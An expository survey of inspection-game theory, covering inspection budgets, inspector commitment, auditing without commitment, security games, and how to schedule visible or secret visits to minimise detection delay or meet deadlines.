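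The running example shows how much the inspectee gains from seeing the visits. One inspection in four periods averages 0.25 per period, above the deterrence threshold of 0.2. If the inspectee could not see the visits, the inspector could inspect each period with equal probability, and the inspectee would comply. If the inspectee can see them, it gains 3.75 on average. Two visible inspections reduce this gain to about 0.79, and three reduce it to about 0.06.

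The inspector could instead inspect each period with probability 0.25, independently of the other periods. The inspectee could then learn nothing about future inspections from past ones, no period would be safe for cheating, and an inspectee with these stakes would comply throughout. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could specify an overall frequency of inspections, with a public randomising device, instead of a fixed number.

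The drawback is that the number of visits becomes uncertain. Over four periods, independent draws with probability 0.25 produce no inspection 32 per cent of the time, exactly one 42 per cent, and two or more 26 per cent. An inspector with staff for only one visit could not keep a promise to inspect this way. If it stopped after the first visit and the inspectee knew its limit, the inspectee could again cheat in the remaining periods without risk of inspection.

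The two methods are more closely related than they look. Multiplying s(n, m) by bⁿ⁻ᵐ/(1 + b)ⁿ turns its terms into the probabilities of getting each number of inspections from 0 to m in n independent draws, each made with the threshold probability p* = 1/(1 + b). Von Stengel's formula therefore amounts to making all n draws in advance, repeating them until they call for at most m inspections, and then following that sequence. The one exception is that the inspector inspects every time once it has as many inspections left as periods.

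When the penalty equals the gain, p* is 1/2 and the draws are tosses of a fair coin. Of the 16 possible results of four tosses, five contain at most one head. Four of these have a head in one of the four positions, and the fifth has none. Given that there is at most one head, each of the five has a probability of 1/5. If there is no head, the inspector uses its visit in the last period, so that period has a total probability of 2/5.

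A fixed budget hurts the inspector by ruling out sequences with many inspections, but this matters less over a long span. Suppose the inspector in the running example has 25 inspections for 100 periods instead of one for four. The average rate is still 0.25, but the expected gain from a single intended violation falls from 3.75 to about 0.36. For an inspectee who intends to violate as often as possible, the expected gain falls from 7.5 to about 1.4. An agency would therefore do better to pool its inspections over a long span than to receive a small allowance each quarter that lapses if unused. Keeping the size of the budget secret should also help, but when a treaty limits the number of visits, the inspectee usually knows the limit.

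### What changes if the inspectee cannot back out

Several later versions of the game change one or two of Dresher's assumptions, which can change the best schedule considerably. In 1976 Thomas and Nisgav studied a smuggler who crosses a strait on one of n nights while a customs boat can patrol on m of them. The smuggler sees the patrols, as in Dresher's game, but must cross once.

With four nights, one patrol and b = 1, customs now patrols on each night with overall probability 1/4, and the smuggler's expected gain is 1/2 instead of 3/5. The gain would also be 1/2 if the smuggler could not see the patrols, so watching helps only someone who can still call off the violation. A smuggler who reaches the last night without having seen a patrol knows that one is coming, but has to cross anyway.

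Avenhaus and Krieger let the smuggler give up smuggling, but only before the first night. The smuggler then stays at home if the share of nights with a patrol, m/n, is above the deterrence threshold. In the running example, one patrol in four nights is enough, even though the smuggler would see it. The same budget does not deter an inspectee who can put off the decision from period to period. The appropriate model therefore depends on how early the inspectee must commit. Someone who has already bought the contraband is closer to Thomas and Nisgav's smuggler, while a plant operator who can divert material on any convenient day is closer to Dresher's inspectee.

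Unreliable inspections can remove the difference between these games. If an inspection catches a violation with a probability below p*, even an inspection that is certain to take place will not deter the inspectee. In Dresher's game, the inspectee will then violate in the last period regardless, so the option of backing out is worthless. Avenhaus and Krieger show that the inspector should again treat all periods alike in this case.

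Thomas and Nisgav also considered the problem with two patrol boats. Baston and Bostock found the value of this game in 1991, and Avenhaus and Krieger supplied the strategies. If the chance that two boats together catch a smuggler is greater than the sum of their separate chances, customs should send both or neither each night. If it is smaller, as when each boat searches independently, customs should send them on separate nights as far as the number of nights allows.

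In other models, the game continues after the inspector has caught a violation. Kolokoltsov and colleagues describe a version by Ferguson and Melolidakis in which a smuggler can also avoid capture by paying a cost no greater than the penalty. In Hohzaki's 2011 game, the smuggler can divide a cargo into portions and send them on different nights. If the chance of detection doesn't depend on the size of the portion, the smuggler should send either the whole cargo or nothing on any given night. But Hohzaki assumes that customs learns after each night how much the smuggler sent, even if customs had no boat out, and it is hard to see how it would. Avenhaus and Krieger note that, as far as they know, none of the models with several violations came from studying a real inspection problem.

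## What does the inspector gain by committing in advance, and why is the commitment hard to keep?

In the games so far, the inspectee has had to work out how often the inspector would come. In Maschler's 1966 paper, the inspector announces a probability of inspection and commits to it. Von Stengel, who extends Maschler's work, points out that only the inspector can plausibly commit first, since an inspectee with a duty to comply can hardly announce that it will violate one time in ten.

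In the running example, the inspector's expected loss drops sharply at the deterrence threshold of 0.2, where the inspectee switches from violating to complying.

| Announced inspection rate | Inspectee's response | Inspector's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | violates | 25 |
| 0.10 | violates | 23.2 |
| 0.19 | violates | 21.58 |
| 0.21 | complies | 0.42 |
| 0.30 | complies | 0.6 |
| 1 | complies | 2 |

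The inspector does best to announce a rate of exactly 0.2, which loses it 0.4 per occasion if the inspectee complies. Without commitment, the inspector inspects just as often but loses 2.5 per occasion, because the inspectee violates a tenth of the time. The inspectee gets 0 either way. Even committing to inspect every time would be better for the inspector than not committing, since it would lose 2 instead of 2.5.

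At exactly 0.2 the inspectee is indifferent between complying and violating. Maschler assumed that an indifferent inspectee does what suits the inspector, which here means complying, and noted that this assumption matters little. If the inspector announces 0.201, violating loses the inspectee 0.05 on average, and the inspector's loss rises only to 0.402. Later authors used this reasoning to prove that the inspectee must comply at 0.2 in equilibrium. If it sometimes violated at 0.2, the inspector would do better with a slightly higher rate, but for any such rate a lower one, still above 0.2, would be better still. The inspector would then have no best announcement, so this could not be an equilibrium.

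An inspector who is unsure how much the inspectee would gain by cheating should leave a larger margin. Announcing an inspection probability of 0.3 instead of 0.2 lowers the inspector's expected payoff by only another 0.2 per occasion.

A committed inspector also benefits from heavier fines. If the fine doubles from 40 to 80, the inspector can lower its inspection rate from 0.2 to 0.11 and the inspectee will still comply. The inspector's loss then falls from 0.4 to 0.22, whereas without commitment the heavier fine left it no better off.

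### When it pays to go first

Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove in general that a party who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in the equilibria of the game with simultaneous choices. The basic reason is that the leader can always announce the strategy it would have played anyway, and with ties resolved in its favour it cannot do worse.

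Committing may not make the inspector any better off, though. In a zero-sum game, when the inspectee is indifferent between complying and violating, so is the inspector, who therefore gains nothing if the inspectee chooses to comply. The inspector in the running example gains from commitment because a violation at the threshold makes no difference to the inspectee but lowers the inspector's payoff by 21 on average.

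Commitment also reduces what the inspectee has to know. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) observe in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that a party who sees the other's strategy can respond without knowing the other's payoffs. The inspector, who commits first, still has to know or at least estimate the inspectee's payoffs.

Leshem and Tabbach compare commitment with a different alternative, in which the enforcer waits for the offender to move and then adjusts enforcement to the actual level of violations. They find that commitment is not always in the enforcer's interest, and that its value depends on how strongly each party responds to the other. An extreme case is an inspector who can see a violation before spending anything to prove it. In the running example, this inspector would always act on a violation, because it would lose 7 by acting and 25 by not acting. The inspectee would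 therefore comply, and the inspector would lose nothing. Most inspectors cannot wait, because they learn about a violation only by inspecting.

Commitment also helps when the inspector has a fixed budget. An example is the game with four periods and one visit, where the penalty equals the inspectee's gain and the inspector loses half as much from a caught violation as from a missed one. Without commitment, the inspectee violates undetected 77 per cent of the time, is caught violating 17 per cent of the time, and never violates in the remaining 6 per cent. The inspector's expected loss is 0.857 times the loss from a missed violation.

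If the inspector commits to the same schedule, the inspectee complies until the visit has taken place. It violates only if the visit is over before the last period, which happens 60 per cent of the time, so the inspector's expected loss falls to 0.6. Since the inspector never catches anyone, this loss no longer depends on how unpleasant a caught violation would be. With the stakes of the running example, commitment reduces the loss from 0.79 to 0.375.

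The commitment has to last, however. If the inspector could commit for just the first of the four periods, its expected loss would fall only slightly, from 0.857 to 0.84.

### The temptation to skip an inspection

Once the inspectee complies, the inspector has a reason to break its promise, because each inspection costs 2 and finds nothing. If the inspector skipped them all and nobody noticed, its loss would fall from 0.4 to 0. But the inspector is better off if it cannot change its mind. An inspectee who expects it to skip inspections will violate, and the two parties end up back in the mixed equilibrium, where the inspector loses 2.5.

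The temptation exists even when visits are already paid for. In the four-period game, an inspector who is sure the inspectee complies while a visit is pending would like to save its visit for the last period. That would reduce its expected loss from 0.6 to 0, provided the inspectee didn't guess the plan. If the inspectee did guess, it would violate in the first period.

A commitment to inspect is harder to defend when it deters cheating. The inspector checks on 20 of every 100 occasions and finds nothing, year after year, and a finance ministry looking for savings will struggle to distinguish these inspections from waste.

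### Contracts when the auditor cannot promise

Economists have studied the same problem in contracts. Khalil (1991), in *Essays on Information Gathering in Principal-Agent Contracts*, notes that earlier models of costly monitoring let the employer write the probability of monitoring into the contract, and considers what happens if the employer cannot. In his model, a firm hires a producer who alone knows whether its own costs are high or low. A low-cost producer can claim high costs to be paid more. The firm can pay for an audit, but it decides whether to do so only after production.

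If all the reports were true, the firm would never audit, and the low-cost producer would start to lie. The firm therefore cannot write a contract that makes the producer always tell the truth. In the article that followed, *Auditing Without Commitment* (Khalil, 1997), the firm also audits more often than it would if it could commit. In the simple inspection game, by contrast, the inspection rate is the same with and without commitment because the inspectee's gain and penalty are fixed. Khalil's firm can change them because it writes the contract.

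The contract has to give the firm a reason to audit and the producer a reason to be honest. As a result, the firm asks a high-cost producer for more output than it would if it knew the true costs. This is probably because a producer that falsely claims high costs earns a little extra on every unit, so an audit can recover more when the order is larger. The firm accepts some inefficient production to make its audits worthwhile. The producer doesn't benefit from the firm's inability to commit, since it earns nothing from its private knowledge, whether its costs are high or low.

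Insurers have a similar problem with claims. In *Contracting under Ex Post Moral Hazard and Non-Commitment*, an insurer that cannot commit to investigating claims has customers who sometimes exaggerate their losses. The best contract pays more than the full value of large losses and, on average, less than the full value of small ones.

### Making the promise visible

Maschler's inspector keeps its promise by using what von Stengel calls a "roulette wheel", a device that decides whether to inspect in each period, with a probability that others can verify. The inspectee must know the odds but not the result. If it knew the result before acting, it could violate safely in the four periods out of five when no inspection was due.

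Such a device could be an urn filled with 20 red balls and 80 white ones in front of the inspectee. In each period, a neutral party draws a ball, shows it only to the inspector and puts it back. A red ball means an inspection. The neutral party publishes the result when the period is over, so the inspectee can check whether the inspector skipped an inspection.

The device makes the inspector's reputation much more effective, although it does not force the inspector to go when the ball drawn is red. Suppose that after a single skipped inspection, inspectees stop believing the promise and both sides play the mixed equilibrium from then on. The inspector then gains 2 once by skipping but loses 2.1 on every later occasion. It will keep its promise as long as the chance of another occasion is at least 49 per cent.

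Without published draws, inspectees can judge the inspector only by how often it comes, which takes a long time. An inspector that has secretly lowered its rate from 0.2 to 0.15 will make 15 inspections on average over a hundred occasions, but one that has kept to 0.2 still has a 13 per cent chance of making 15 or fewer. In the meantime, the dishonest inspector saves money and the inspectees don't know that they could gain by violating.

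Reputation is also limited because a party can build one only for what outsiders can observe. If two actions look the same from outside, everyone will expect the party to choose whichever suits it better at the time. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) analyses this limit. In one of its examples, the leader has four possible actions and gets a payoff of 2 without commitment and 6.5 with full commitment. If outsiders can tell only which of two pairs the action belongs to, the leader gets 3.5.

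This matters for inspections because outsiders can see a visit more easily than how carefully the inspector looked. Suppose the inspector in the running example can make a token visit that costs 0.5 instead of 2, looks like a real inspection and never finds anything. If the inspectee always complied, every visit would be a token one. A thorough inspection costs 1.5 more, and finding a violation gains the inspector 20 before that extra cost, so the inspector will be thorough only if the inspectee violates at least 7.5 per cent of the time.

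The inspector does best by committing to visit one time in five, with the inspectee violating just often enough to keep the visits thorough. The inspector's loss is then about 1.98, compared with 0.4 under full commitment and 2.5 without any. The visible part of the inspection accounts for a quarter of its cost, and the commitment brings the same share of the possible gain. These two shares are equal whatever the token visit costs. Announced visit rates should therefore work well where most of the expense is in getting an inspector to the site, and poorly where most of it is in reading the documents there.

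### Giving the decision to someone else

A government that cannot trust itself to keep auditing may be able to appoint someone who will. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989) study this idea for income tax audits in *Delegation as Commitment*, assuming that the public can observe only totals, not the details of audit policy. The government can achieve the same welfare as under full commitment by giving a manager authority over audits and a simple incentive scheme based on these totals. It cannot achieve that welfare by keeping the authority and committing itself to the same totals.

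In the running example, a ministry could pay an agency slightly more than 2 for each inspection, up to 20 inspections per hundred occasions. The agency would carry out all 20 even if everyone complied, because it would be paid for each inspection whether or not it found anything.

The ministry is still tempted to stop inspections once inspectees comply, because it could privately agree with the agency to end them and share the savings. The contract therefore deters cheating only if it is public and hard to change. Paying the agency per visit also encourages token visits.

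The agency may also make deals with the inspectee. Khalil and Lawarrée (2006), in *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment*, show that an auditor can be useless, even with very stiff penalties for fraud, if the auditor's independence is easy enough to compromise. Their model supports using independent, external auditors, so a government that delegates inspections has to consider whom it hires as well as how it pays them.

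*Mediated audits* (Pollrich, 2017) uses an outsider in another way. The principal keeps the power to audit, but the other party reports to a mediator, who then selects a contract at random and shows the principal the contract but not the report. This lets the mediator control how much the principal learns. Leaving the principal in some doubt can help, because a principal who could infer from the report that an audit would find nothing would have no reason to carry it out.

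### Paying for catches

Without commitment, rewarding inspectors for the violations they catch reduces violations, both in the model and in Rauhut's laboratory experiment. But such rewards cannot replace commitment, because inspectors earn them only if there are violations to catch. In the running example, a reward of r gives a violation rate of 2/(20 + r). It takes a reward of 180 to bring violations down to 1 per cent, and no reward can bring them down to zero. Some organisations plant errors for their checkers to find, so that careful work can earn a reward even when everyone complies.

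Rewarding an inspector who can commit may even be harmful. In *Rewarding policemen increases crime*, Andreozzi (2004) studies an inspection game in which the inspector commits to a strategy first, and finds that stronger incentives to enforce the law make violations more frequent.

An inspector who sets its rate in advance also decides, in effect, whether there will be violations, and a reward for catches makes violations less bad for the inspector. In the running example, if all inspectees are alike, the reward has to be enormous to change the rate the inspector announces. The reward must exceed 105 before the inspector prefers to announce a rate just below 0.2, so that everyone violates and it can collect rewards for those it catches.

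If inspectees differ, a modest reward for catching violators can be enough to make the inspector tolerate some violations. Suppose that 97 per cent of inspectees gain 10 from a violation and 3 per cent gain 40, and that the inspector cannot tell which are which. The inspection probabilities needed to deter the two groups are 0.2 and 0.5. Announcing 0.5 deters everyone and costs the inspector 1 per occasion. Announcing 0.2 lets the more tempted 3 per cent violate and costs 1.03, so without a reward the inspector chooses 0.5. A reward of 10 per catch lowers the cost of announcing 0.2 to 0.97, so the inspector switches to 0.2 and violations rise from zero to 3 per cent.

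In this example, a reward for catching violators increases violations only if the inspector can fix its inspection rate before the inspectees act and the reward is large enough that the inspector does better by tolerating some violators than by deterring them. An employer considering such a reward should therefore first check whether the inspector can already commit to a rate. If it can, a payment tied to the level of compliance would be safer.

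### When the inspectee cannot see the promise

An announcement works only if the inspectee hears it and believes it. This has been a practical concern in security games, which are closely related to inspection games. In a security game, a defender spreads a limited number of guards over several targets and an attacker chooses one to attack. Los Angeles International Airport has used software based on such games to place checkpoints and dog patrols, and the US Federal Air Marshals Service has used it to assign marshals to flights. The software assumes that attackers watch the guards long enough to learn how likely each target is to be guarded, but some attackers may not bother, or may be unable to recognise undercover officers.

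Korzhyk and colleagues found that the defender often doesn't need to know whether the attacker is watching. If the attacker strikes only one target, and any guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover just some of them, then every optimal strategy for a defender who commits is also an equilibrium strategy for the simultaneous game. The airport patrols meet the condition on guards because each guard covers one place at a time, but the air marshals don't, because a marshal who flies out also has to fly back.

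The simple inspection game has the same property, since the inspector's rate is 0.2 with or without commitment. An inspector who doesn't know whether the inspectee has heard the announcement can still use that rate. The inspector's loss may range from 0.4 to 2.5, depending on how the inspectee responds.

When guards have to cover targets in fixed groups, the two strategies can differ. In one example from Korzhyk and colleagues, a single guard can protect either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. The attacker has no interest in 3 and 4, and the defender would much rather see an attack on target 1 than on target 2. A defender who can commit sends the guard to targets 3 and 4 half the time. This leaves target 1 exposed enough for the attacker to choose it, and the defender's payoff is 9.5. If the attacker isn't watching, time spent at targets 3 and 4 is wasted, so the guard stays at 1 and 2.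 The attacker then chooses target 2, and the defender's payoff is −2. The committed defender, like the inspector who visits honest inspectees, has to keep doing something that looks pointless.

To see how common such cases are, Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each of many combinations of guards and groups. With a single attack, the optimal commitment failed to be an equilibrium strategy in fewer than 6 per cent of the games, and the share fell to zero as they allowed more groups. The mismatch was much more common when the attacker could strike two or three targets at once. The payoffs were random, so the percentages are a poor guide to any particular airport. Still, the results suggest that a defender facing several simultaneous attacks needs to consider more carefully whether the attacker can observe its strategy.

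Korzhyk and colleagues also propose a model for a defender who is unsure whether the attacker can observe its strategy. The defender chooses its odds, and the attacker sees them with some known probability. To apply this model to the running example, suppose that only some inspectees can see the inspector's true rate, and that the others expect it to be 0.2 and comply. If the inspector stops inspecting, it saves 0.4 per occasion but loses 25 whenever the inspectee can see the rate, because that inspectee will violate. Stopping therefore leaves the inspector worse off if more than 1.6 per cent of inspectees can see the rate, so a few well-informed inspectees can be enough to make it keep inspecting as the others expect.

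This outcome is not guaranteed. At a rate of 0.2, inspectees who cannot see the rate are indifferent between complying and violating, and the game has other equilibria in which some of them violate. In the worst of these, the inspector again loses 2.5. The inspector can rule out these equilibria only by showing the rate to everyone it wants to deter.

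## When should inspections come if what matters is how soon a violation is found?

In Dresher's game, an inspectee that isn't inspected in the period of its violation is never caught. But many violations go on for months, and the inspector will eventually discover them. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, give the example of a plant that lets its waste run into a river. Every day until an inspector tests the water, the plant saves money and the damage grows. Here the two parties are in conflict over the detection time, the delay between the start of a violation and its discovery.

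The standard model covers a reference period, such as a year, that runs from time 0 to time 1. A thorough inspection at time 0 confirms that there is no violation, and another at time 1 is certain to find any that has started since. The inspector can make one interim visit between them. The inspectee starts a violation at some moment, and the next inspection finds it. A violation that starts at the exact moment of the interim visit is not found until time 1. The inspectee gains the time between the start of the violation and its detection, and the inspector loses the same amount, so the game is zero-sum. We assume for now that the inspectee is sure to violate and that inspections never err.

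If the inspectee knows the visit will come at time t, it can start violating at once and gain t, or start just after the visit and gain 1 − t. The inspector therefore does best to come halfway through the period. The delay is then 0.5, or six months if the period is a year.

### One visit at a secret time

Now suppose that the inspectee neither knows the inspection date nor notices the visit, as when an official takes water samples downstream. As in the simple inspection game, no fixed plan is stable, so the inspector and the inspectee both have to choose at random when to act.

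Let f(x) be the density of the inspector's visit, so that the visit falls within a short interval dx after time x with probability f(x)dx. An inspectee about to start at x can ask what it would gain by waiting for that short interval. Usually the visit falls outside the interval, and waiting shortens the violation by dx, because the inspection that ends it comes no later than before. But if the visit falls within the interval, the inspectee has avoided it, and the violation lasts until the end of the period instead of ending almost at once. That is a gain of 1 − x. The inspectee is indifferent if f(x)(1 − x) = 1, which gives

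f(x) = 1/(1 − x).

The density rises until time 1 − 1/e (about 0.632), when the total probability reaches 1. The inspector therefore never comes later than that, which in a calendar year is 19 August.

If an inspectee starts violating at time 0, the violation is found at the visit, which comes on average at time 1/e, or about 0.368. The density makes the inspectee indifferent among all starts up to time 0.632, so each has the same expected delay. A later start comes after the visit, when less than 0.368 of the period remains. The inspectee therefore cannot expect a delay of more than 0.368 of the period. Over a year this is 4.4 months, compared with six for a visit at a known time.

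The inspectee can also make sure of getting this much. It starts at once with probability 1/e, and the probability that it has started by time x is

G(x) = 1/(e(1 − x)),

which reaches 1 at the same cut-off of 0.632. If the inspector postpones its visit from x by dx, every violation already under way lasts dx longer, which costs G(x)dx on average. In return, the visit catches violations that start during dx and would otherwise have lasted until the end, which saves (1 − x)G′(x)dx, where G′ is the density of the starting time. With this G the cost and the saving are equal, so all dates up to the cut-off are equally good for the inspector. Later dates are worse, because by then the violation is sure to have started.

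To carry out its side of the solution, the inspector can draw a single random number u between 0 and 1 and visit at time 1 − e⁻ᵘ. If u is 0.5, the visit comes at time 0.393, in late May. This leaves the last four months of the year without visits, but a violation that starts in October can run for at most three months.

Randomising shortens the average delay but makes some delays very long. When both sides play this way, the violation lasts more than half the period about 26 per cent of the time, whereas it never lasts that long with a known visit halfway through.

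An inspector may also be able to come only on certain dates. *On the Asymptotic Behavior of a Discrete Time Inspection Game* (Krieger, 2008) solves the game for a limited number of equally spaced dates. With four possible dates, the inspector should choose the first with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/3 and the third with probability 5/12, and never the fourth. The inspectee starts the violation at once with probability 1/2, just after the first date with probability 1/6, and just after the second with probability 1/3. The expected delay before detection is 0.433.

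An inspector that makes only one visit still benefits from having more possible dates for it. If the visit can come only at the end of a quarter, the expected delay over a year is 5.5 months. Allowing month-ends reduces it to about 4.7 months. As the number of dates grows, the delay approaches 1/e of a year, or about 4.4 months, so month-ends provide most of the possible gain. Krieger points out that this limit had to be proved, because the payoff jumps when the violation starts at the moment of the visit.

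### Several secret visits

*Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections* (Diamond, 1982) gives the general solution. It also applies in engineering, to a machine whose failure goes unnoticed until someone checks it. An engineer who has no idea when the machine will fail can prepare for the worst by scheduling inspections as if an opponent chose the time of failure.

With two visits, the first falls in the first five months of the year and the second between then and mid-October. The inspector again draws only one random number, which fixes both dates. If it is 0.5, the visits come after 2.6 and 7.8 months. The larger the number, the later both visits are. The expected delay is 1/(e(e − 1)), or 0.214, of the period, about 2.6 months.

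An early first visit has to be followed by an early second one, because a violation can start soon after the first visit and the second limits how long it goes undetected. If the inspector instead drew each date separately, with the same odds as before for each visit, a late second visit could follow an early first one. An inspectee that started a violation after about 2.4 months could then expect it to go undetected for 3.1 months instead of 2.6.

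For three visits, the expected delay is 0.150. Diamond found that as the number of visits k grows, the delay rapidly approaches 1/(2k + 2/3), which is already accurate to three decimal places for two visits.

### When the inspectee sees the visits

Inspections can realistically be kept secret when they use remote cameras or samples taken outside a plant, but an inspector who enters the plant is hard to miss. *Playing for Time* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2005) studies an inspectee that plans step by step. In models of this kind, the inspectee decides at the beginning whether to start a violation, and if it holds back, it decides again after each visit.

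Avenhaus and Krieger show that the inspector should now space its k visits equally. The inspectee's best moments to start a violation are then time 0 and just after each visit, each giving a delay of 1/(k + 1). No other schedule does better, because the inspectee can choose among these k + 1 moments with equal probability, which makes its expected delay the average gap between inspections. The gaps add up to 1, so that average is 1/(k + 1) wherever the inspector puts its visits.

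| Interim visits | Expected delay, secret visits | Expected delay, visible visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.214 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.150 | 0.250 |
| 10 | 0.048 | 0.091 |

When there are many visits, keeping them secret cuts the detection delay almost by half. An inspectee that sees the visits can start a violation just after one and go undetected until the next. If it cannot see them, it starts at some unknown point within a gap and goes undetected for about half the gap on average. Three secret visits are nearly as good as six visible ones, so there is a strong case for spending money on concealment if each visit is expensive.

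When the visits are visible, the inspector can publish its timetable without losing anything. Avenhaus and Krieger report that practitioners sometimes resist this conclusion because they feel that unpredictability must help. In the model, the inspector can randomise the dates as long as their averages stay the same and the visits stay in order, but it gains nothing by doing so.

Even this freedom depends on the inspectee making decisions only at the beginning and after visits. Suppose a single visit is equally likely to come on the second day of the year or the second-last, so that its average date is still the middle of the year. An inspectee free to start at any time would wait until the third day. It could then violate undetected for almost the entire year, whether or not the visit had already taken place.

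### What each kind of information is worth

An inspector may not know whether the inspectee can see its visits. The next table compares two ways of scheduling one visit. In both cases, the inspectee is assumed to know which method the inspector uses and to respond as well as it can.

| Schedule for one visit | Expected delay if the inspectee cannot see the visit | Expected delay if it can |
|---|---|---|
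| Fixed, halfway through the period | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Random, with density 1/(1 − x) | 0.368 | 0.632 |

Under the random schedule, an inspectee that can see the visit waits for it and then starts the violation. The visit comes at 0.368 of the period on average, so the violation goes undetected for an average of 0.632 of the period. Learning the date in advance would raise this expected delay only slightly, to about 0.67.

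The random schedule gains 0.132 if the visit stays secret and loses the same amount if it does not, so an inspector choosing between the two schedules should randomise only if it thinks the visit is more likely than not to stay secret.

Avenhaus and Krieger classify inspection games by whether each party plans everything at the beginning or proceeds step by step, which gives four combinations. The inspectee's way of planning makes a large difference, as the tables show. But in the solved cases they know of, an inspector that chooses each date only after the previous visit does no better or worse against a given kind of inspectee than one that fixes all its dates on the first day.

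This is probably because the inspector learns nothing useful along the way. A visit that uncovers the violation ends the game, so the inspector needs a plan only for the case in which it has found nothing so far, and it can make that plan at the start. Similarly, an inspectee that cannot see the visits gains nothing by delaying its decision. An inspector that received tip-offs between visits should not fix its dates in advance.

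The classification also depends on whether visits can happen at any time or only on certain dates, which errors can occur in an inspection, and whether the inspector cares about the length of the delay or about a deadline. In a 2018 paper, Avenhaus and Krieger count about 64 possible models, many of which are still unsolved.

### From delay to deterrence

In every case so far, the inspectee violates, so the best inspection dates depend only on the number of visits and on what the inspectee can see. The inspector doesn't need to estimate anyone's gains or penalties to choose these dates, but does need those estimates to find out whether the inspectee would rather comply.

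In the simplest version, the inspectee gains a fixed amount for each month of undetected violation and receives a fixed penalty on discovery. Any violation is eventually penalized, because the final inspection finds whatever the earlier ones missed. The inspectee complies if the penalty is greater than its expected gain before discovery.

Suppose that each month of undetected violation is worth 1 to the inspectee and the penalty is 5. A visit known to come halfway through the year does not deter violation, since six months of violation are worth more than the penalty. A visit at a secret time drawn from the density above does deter it, because the expected delay before detection is only 4.4 months. If the inspectee can see the visits, the inspector needs two, which reduce the longest possible delay to four months.

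The inspector then has some choice of dates. The two visible visits deter as long as no gap between inspections reaches five months, so they could come after four and eight months or after three and seven and a half. Avenhaus and Canty likewise find sets of equilibria in which the inspectee either certainly complies or certainly violates. An inspector whose only aim is deterrence can therefore fit its visits around holidays and staff shortages, provided that the penalty is high enough to deter even when the visits are unevenly spaced.

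### When detection counts only before a deadline

All these results assume that each extra day of delay does the same harm. This is doubtful even for pollution, which Rothenstein and Zamir note can become irreversible. Diamond's paper includes a procedure for calculating the best schedule when the harm per day varies. In the extreme case, all the harm comes at once. For example, if a state needs three months to turn stolen material into parts for a bomb, discovery at any point in those three months prevents the bomb, but later discovery is too late.

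The 2001 paper *Timely inspection and deterrence* defines the critical time as the time within which the inspector must detect a violation. Nuclear safeguards set such deadlines for different materials. In a critical-time game, the inspector wins if it meets the deadline and loses if it misses it, no matter by how much.

If violations must be found within three months, an inspector can guarantee this over a one-year period by visiting at the ends of March, June and September, in addition to the final inspection at the end of the year. If it can make only one visit before the final inspection, and does so in secret, it should choose one of these three dates with equal probability. For any violation that starts before the end of September, exactly one of the dates falls within the following three months, so the chance of timely detection is 1/3. The final inspection always catches later violations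 in time.

The inspectee can keep the chance of being caught in time down to 1/3 by starting the violation at the beginning of January, April or July with equal probability, because a single visit can catch at most one of these three violations in time. Two secret visits would raise the chance to 2/3.

This schedule is very different from the one that minimises the expected delay. With the density 1/(1 − x), the inspector never comes after 19 August, so a violation that starts at the end of August always runs past the deadline. The quarter-end schedule allows an expected delay of six months, no better than a known visit halfway through the year. Avenhaus presents inspections over time as an example of how sensitive the best strategy can be to the model's assumptions. An agency therefore has to decide whether it wants to shorten violations or detect them by a deadline before it calculates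 inspection dates.

Under a deadline, the inspectee gains by watching the inspector only if it can still decide not to violate, as with the smuggler crossing the strait. Krieger (2020), in *Analysis Of A Discrete Time Critical Time Se-No Inspection Game*, counts both Dresher's game and the smuggler's crossing among the critical-time games, because in each an inspection in a later period comes too late.

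With the stakes of the running example and no penalty for late discovery, one secret visit a year is enough to deter the inspectee, because 1/3 is above the threshold of 0.2. If the inspectee can see the visit, the two parties play Dresher's game with three periods, and the inspectee gains about 2.9 on average. In *A sequential attribute sampling inspection game for item facilities*, Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus (2001) look for the conditions for deterrence in a harder version of the problem, in which the inspector must meet a deadline at a store holding many identical items.

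## Is a random schedule always better than a predictable one?

An inspector whose visits are visible loses nothing by publishing the timetable if a violation, once started, continues until the next inspection uncovers it. But many violations are easy to interrupt. A restaurant owner who knows the date of an inspection can clean the kitchen the day before and neglect it again the day after, so the inspector always finds it clean, even if it is dirty the rest of the time. Economists call this window dressing, and it is the usual argument for random visits.

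Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, found that American nursing homes also used more and better staff during an inspection, admitted fewer patients and temporarily discharged more. Nearly all of these changes ended as soon as the inspection was over.

In some economic models where the inspector commits to a schedule in advance, however, a fixed timetable is best. Which schedule is best depends mainly on what an inspection reveals and on whether an inspectee who cheats is still there when the inspector arrives.

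### Announcing what the inspector will check

Inspectors face a similar choice about what to inspect. A teacher, for example, can announce the topics of a test or keep them secret. Edward Lazear concluded in 2006 that checks should be predictable when checking is very costly and random otherwise, according to *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020).

Suppose a course has ten topics and, as in the running example, a student gains 10 by skipping a topic but loses 40 if the test covers it. The student will study a topic only if the chance that it is tested is at least 0.2. A teacher who can test two topics should keep them secret, because each topic then has a 0.2 chance of being tested and the student studies all ten. If the teacher can test only one, secrecy lowers that chance to 0.1 and the student studies nothing. Announcing the topic is then better,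 because the student will at least study that one.

The second teacher can do better still by naming five topics and drawing one of them at random, which gets all five studied. *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball and Knoepfle, 2023) describes Lazear's result as showing that an inspector uses the fewest resources by spreading checks evenly at random over the occasions on which it wants compliance. An inspector short of resources should therefore announce where it will not look and keep secret which of the remaining places it will check.

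In Lazear's model, a check reveals only what the inspectee is doing at that moment. Most inspectors also see traces of what happened earlier.

### When the effect of effort fades

Varas and colleagues study a regulator whose inspections reveal whether the quality of a firm's product is high or low. Quality is redrawn at random times, and the more effort the firm is making at that moment, the more likely the new draw is to be high. The regulator publishes each result but imposes no fines, and the firm earns more when the public believes its quality is high. Each inspection costs the regulator a fixed amount, and the regulator wants the firm to make full effort all the time.

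Effort today benefits the firm at the next inspection, unless quality has been randomly redrawn by then. Let T be the time until that inspection, r the rate at which the firm discounts future earnings and λ the rate at which quality is redrawn. The firm makes full effort if the expected value of exp(−(r + λ)T) is at least a threshold q, which rises with the cost of effort. This condition must hold at every moment, including the day after an inspection.

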